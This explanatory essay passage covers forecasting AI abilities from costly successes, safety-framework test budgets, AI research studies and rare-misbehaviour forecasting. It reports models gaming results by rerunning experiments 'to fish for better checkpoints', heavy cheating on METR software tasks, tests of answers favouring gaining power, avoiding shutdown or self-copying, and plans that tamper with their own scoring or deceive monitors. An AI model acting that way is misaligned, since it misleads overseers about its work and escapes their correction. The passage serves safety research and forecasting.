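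This makes biological tests harder to interpret than cyber tests. An evaluator can give a model ten times as many tokens and see whether it answers more written questions correctly, but the answers don't show whether a person could carry out the work with the model's help. Testing that directly would mean watching people attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every budget. The flat curve on HealthBench is weak evidence about laboratory help, because giving medical advice is a different skill.

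For these reasons, an expensive success on a biological test probably gives a longer warning than one on a cyber test. How much longer depends less on token prices than on how much practical skill the model can replace.

### Test budgets and safety margins

Developers can't test a model continuously, so they need some assurance that it won't become dangerous between tests. The leading companies' first safety frameworks therefore spaced tests by increases in training compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase.

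These margins were small compared with the growth in compute. Training compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods multiply its effect by ten each year, according to Epoch AI. Effective compute therefore grows fortyfold a year, doubling in a little over two months and growing sixfold in about six months. None of the three margins accounted for users who spend more on running a finished model, which can reveal new abilities without further training.

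Later versions rely less on a fixed multiple. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses an alert threshold, which should trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's 2024 revision asked testers to use enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could get from a model. This is a better principle than a fixed number of tokens, because the right budget depends on the attacker. A government agency can afford far more attempts than a criminal with a stolen credit card. OpenAI's 2025 version has two levels. Models at the "high" level need safeguards before release, and models at the "critical" level also need them during development.

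Two companies restricted access to dangerous cyber abilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, mainly so that the partners could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It described the results of outside cyber tests as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities. Both companies set these limits before any model had solved Irregular's hardest challenges.

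A developer could set the test budget with the waiting-time formula. Let *b* be the most that a worrying attacker would pay for one success, *g* the factor by which the cost falls each year, and *T* the number of years until the next test. The test should then cover a cost per success of at least

*b* × *g*ᵀ.

If prices fall 50-fold a year, the median rate Epoch AI found, and the developer tests every six months, the margin *g*ᵀ is about seven. An attacker who would pay $1,000 today could buy by the next test what now costs $7,000. The margin is three at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 30 at the high end. The cost per success should include failed attempts, as AISI and Irregular recommend. This cost usually falls at first as the budget per attempt grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong.

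If an attacker can already afford a success, the developer should treat the ability as present, even if the model succeeds only once in many attempts. An attacker often needs only one success, and in a cyberattack it is usually obvious which attempt worked. If a success costs more than any likely attacker would pay, the developer has some time to prepare safeguards and warn the people who defend the systems at risk. Suppose a success costs $100,000 and the attacker can pay $1,000. If the cost falls 50-fold a year, the attacker will be able to afford a success in 14 months. If it falls fivefold a year, that will take almost three years.

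Open-weight models need more caution because a developer can't withdraw one after releasing it. The developer should test the model at the budgets attackers will be able to afford throughout the years it may be in use. For a single finished model, costs fall mainly as hardware and the software around the model improve, so *g* is probably much smaller than for the market as a whole. If the cost halved every year, a model in use for five years would need a margin of 32.

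The formula doesn't help when a model fails at every budget. As with Jones's Hex networks, that failure applies only to the model tested, so the developer still has to test the next model from the beginning.

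## Studies of AI research ability, rare misbehaviour and alignment methods

When a model breaks into a test network, it finds a flag that proves it succeeded. Success is harder to recognise in AI research, and harder still in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Forecasters care a great deal about both. An AI system that could do AI research, even slowly and expensively, might speed up the development of every other ability.

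### Rediscovering a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery that human researchers had already made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had to invent a method of post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The method had to match SDPO, the researchers' method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

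Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline, but it made training slower. At equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeatedly running nearly identical experiments and keeping the best score. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method has no effect and scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. A useless method therefore looks better as the model uses more compute on reruns, and a forecaster could mistake the noise for a scaling curve.

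Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So these models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

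The comparison is slightly biased against the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Many human teams with 3,000 processor-hours would also have found nothing, though nobody measured how many.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task, which was to answer the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The human authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper.

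The agents did all the engineering without human help, but reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

More money would probably not have helped. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers read the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

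Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But blind review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

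### More time on tasks with a score

Neither study varied the budget, so neither gives a scaling curve. METR did vary it in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from AI research that a program can score automatically. It compared the best AI agents of the time with human experts:

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
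| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

As the time grew 16-fold, the ratio of the scores shifted eightfold in the experts' favour. The agents made quick progress and then levelled off, which is the opposite of how a slow working prototype behaves.

Later models start from a higher level, as better-trained networks did in Hex. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes the task of making a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. GPT-5.4 got it down to 1,523 cycles in about two hours. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 1,548 after far more than two hours, and the best human result in two hours was 1,790. Someone trying to predict in 2025 whether AI would reach 1,523 cycles would have learned only a little by giving Sonnet 4.5 more time.

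Agents have also beaten a human baseline in a contest to train a small language model quickly, according to Kirgis and colleagues. But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that the human entries include different kinds of contribution. In October 2024, original human research produced Muon, a method that cut training time in the contest by 21 percent. In January 2026, an AI system made a piece of code used by AlphaFold run more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set that task said the strategy resembled the best human ones, "but executed better". The two gains are similar in size, but only Muon was a new idea that other researchers could build on.

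Models do worse when they have to decide for themselves what to measure. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a test in which five models had 12 hours for each research challenge and designed their own experiments and measures. All five fell below the target. METR included similar tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving exponentially on some abilities, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

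By late 2026, there were fast, working prototypes of an AI research engineer. There was only a partial prototype of an AI that could do research as a whole, and nobody had shown that running it for longer would make it a good researcher.

### Faster research without an AI researcher

AI is nevertheless speeding up research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and infers that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

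The estimate doesn't conflict with the rejected papers. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*).

AI would have to do only 41 percent of the work to reach a factor of 1.7, and that share could be entirely engineering. A factor of ten would require AI to do 90 percent, probably including much of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

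OpenAI and Anthropic describe a larger role for AI. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though they note that the smaller model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* also reports Anthropic's claim that humans now make less than 10% of decisions about the direction of research. Even if that percentage is accurate, it may mean little, because one decision to abandon a project can matter more than a hundred about how to run it.

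Research also needs computing power for experiments, so AI researchers who think faster may still have to wait for results. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest version of this objection, since extra AI labour has evidently helped without a matching increase in experiments. He still thinks that a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

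### How forecasts treat a coder that is too slow

Two forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deal with slow prototypes in different ways. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines its milestone, the superhuman coder, as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, "while being much faster and cheaper". One of its two methods estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, then adds time for the remaining steps. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by forecasters at FutureSearch, describes the end point as doing all the coding in AI research at a reasonable cost and at 30 times the speed of the best engineer.

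On this definition, a coder that matched the best engineer but was too slow would arrive before the forecast date. Suppose it also cost 30 times too much. If prices fell 50-fold a year, the median rate Epoch AI found, it would be cheap enough in about ten months. If they fell fivefold a year, it would take just over two years.

AI Futures Project's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. By 2026 the group was defining it as an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Cost and speed matter only if they affect that choice. A system that wrote perfect code at a hundred times an engineer's cost would not qualify, so the forecast date is when any slow stage would end, not when it would begin.

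The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a person and so says nothing about how long the AI took or what it cost. It adjusts the trend for growth in computing, the shortage of computing for experiments, and the help that AI gives to research. The forecaster must also choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lowered this figure from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that he did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a time horizon that doubles every four months, his estimate at the time, that choice alone brings the date forward by

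log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3 months.

Together with faster measured progress, it helped to move his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the group acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Uplift measures usefulness directly, so a coder that is too slow to help adds nothing. But uplift is hard to measure. If it were known only to lie between 1.3 and 3, uplift minus one could be anything from 0.3 to 2, a difference of 2.7 doublings.

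In November, largely because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, all the forecasters behind the latest update came to expect an AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Since one uncertain measurement moved the forecast so far, there is good reason to expect it to move again.

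### Forecasting rare misbehaviour

The same reasoning can apply to a model's unwanted behaviour, with the number of queries in place of the amount of compute. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. A harmful response that appears once in a million queries will probably not show up in the tests, but it will appear many times a day after release.

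Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict rare behaviours from small samples. (This is a different Jones from the one who ran the Hex experiments.) A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability of producing a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a one in ten thousand chance of producing the behaviour.

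Their method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Plot how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows, on scales that make the relationship nearly a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

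If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst query among *n*, the straight line means that

−ln *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are numbers fitted to the test results. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in ten thousand. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, and it should fall by another third with every further tenfold increase:

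| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (predicted) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (predicted) |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. The method was too optimistic 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the most dangerous ones.

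A model can also be risky even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

To test for misaligned actions, the team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind that developers use to adapt a model to a job, such as sales or medical advice. Under each set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding being shut down, or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the most important cases, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively, so the advantage was modest. Multiple-choice answers may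 also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can take real actions.

The straight line has limits, like every scaling curve. Jones and colleagues never extended it by more than a factor of a thousand, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. They also assumed that users send the same kinds of queries as testers. Someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics after each refusal and may find a dangerous query much sooner than the line predicts.

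### Ability and tendency

These forecasts cover one finished model as it answers more queries. They don't predict what the next model will do, because misbehaviour depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. An ability is what a model can do when it tries, and a tendency is how often it does something when it could do otherwise. Claude Fable 5 refused all of the cyberattack challenges, so its score of zero shows a tendency to refuse them, not whether it could solve them.

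Ability and misbehaviour can be hard to separate even in an ordinary test. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so this figure may understate its ability.

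More compute generally makes later models more able, which is why a costly success is a useful warning. No such trend holds for tendencies, because training can push them either way. The expected number of incidents is

number of uses × probability of misbehaviour per use.

If use grows tenfold and the next model misbehaves a hundredth as often, incidents fall by a factor of ten. But if the next model's training accidentally rewards the misbehaviour, it could go from once in a million uses to common in a single release, without any slow stage in between.

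Tests of ability still give useful warning of the kinds of misbehaviour that also require a difficult ability, such as deceiving people who are watching closely. A model that fails to deceive its monitors at any compute budget, even when testers tell it to try, is unlikely to succeed by accident. Once a model can deceive them, its good behaviour depends on its tendencies, which developers have to measure again for every model.

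### Alignment on a computer the size of Jupiter

If a correct but impossibly slow method of alignment existed, researchers could work on making it faster. In 2015 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that nobody had such a method. He recommended looking for problems that researchers couldn't solve even with vast computing power and very simple goals, because such problems show where basic ideas are missing.

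His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, whose only task is to make as much diamond as possible. The computer would have to build a model of the world from its observations, predict the results of different plans, and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. With unlimited computing power, it could build the model by considering every possible program that might be generating its observations and keeping the ones that fit. But those programs would only predict what its sensors will report. None would come with labels showing which parts represent carbon atoms, so the computer couldn't count the diamond in a predicted future. The labels would also have to stay correct as the computer's understanding changed, for instance when it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles.

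The problem becomes much easier if an indestructible box scores the results. The program can then search for whatever gets the highest score, and Soares wrote that researchers roughly knew how to solve any such problem by brute force. But if the box can be broken, the plan with the highest score is probably to open it and change the score.

Shannon's exhaustive search would solve chess given unlimited computing power, and later chess programs could approximate it. In 2015, nobody could write such a program for alignment, so on Soares's view neither cheaper hardware nor a bigger budget would by itself bring a solution closer.

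Critics replied that imagining unlimited computing can make the problem harder. The computer would predict the far future in enormous detail, and people would have to say which of countless strange outcomes they prefer. They suggested that it might be easier to start with a limited system with simple goals and a simple picture of the world, and to let both develop together, as they do in children. Soares answered that a programmer can always leave the extra power unused. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the thought experiment may draw researchers towards problems that no real system will have. A system with limited computing needs several rough models of the world for different purposes, and may never have to find diamond in one perfect model.

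More compute can also make a system less safe. Suppose a program scores possible plans and picks the best, and one plan in a million gets a perfect score by tampering with the scoring. A search of 1,000 plans has a 0.1 percent chance of including such a plan. A search of ten million is almost certain to include one, and will choose it. Tests on a small computer would make the program look safe, even though the program and its goal are the same in both cases.

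Soares described a real case from 2002 in which two researchers used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that produces a steady oscillation. One unexpected solution left out the capacitors that human designers rely on and used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that did not model radio waves would never have revealed this solution.

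Having experts check everything an AI system does is the closest thing today to a slow method of alignment. It works only while the experts can tell good work from bad, and cheaper computing doesn't make them faster. AI systems might eventually do some of the checking, or invent a better method. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which teams of AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than the human researchers in a limited comparison. But their work could be scored automatically because the researchers could reliably measure the strong model's performance. People won't have such a score when they supervise a system whose work they can't judge.
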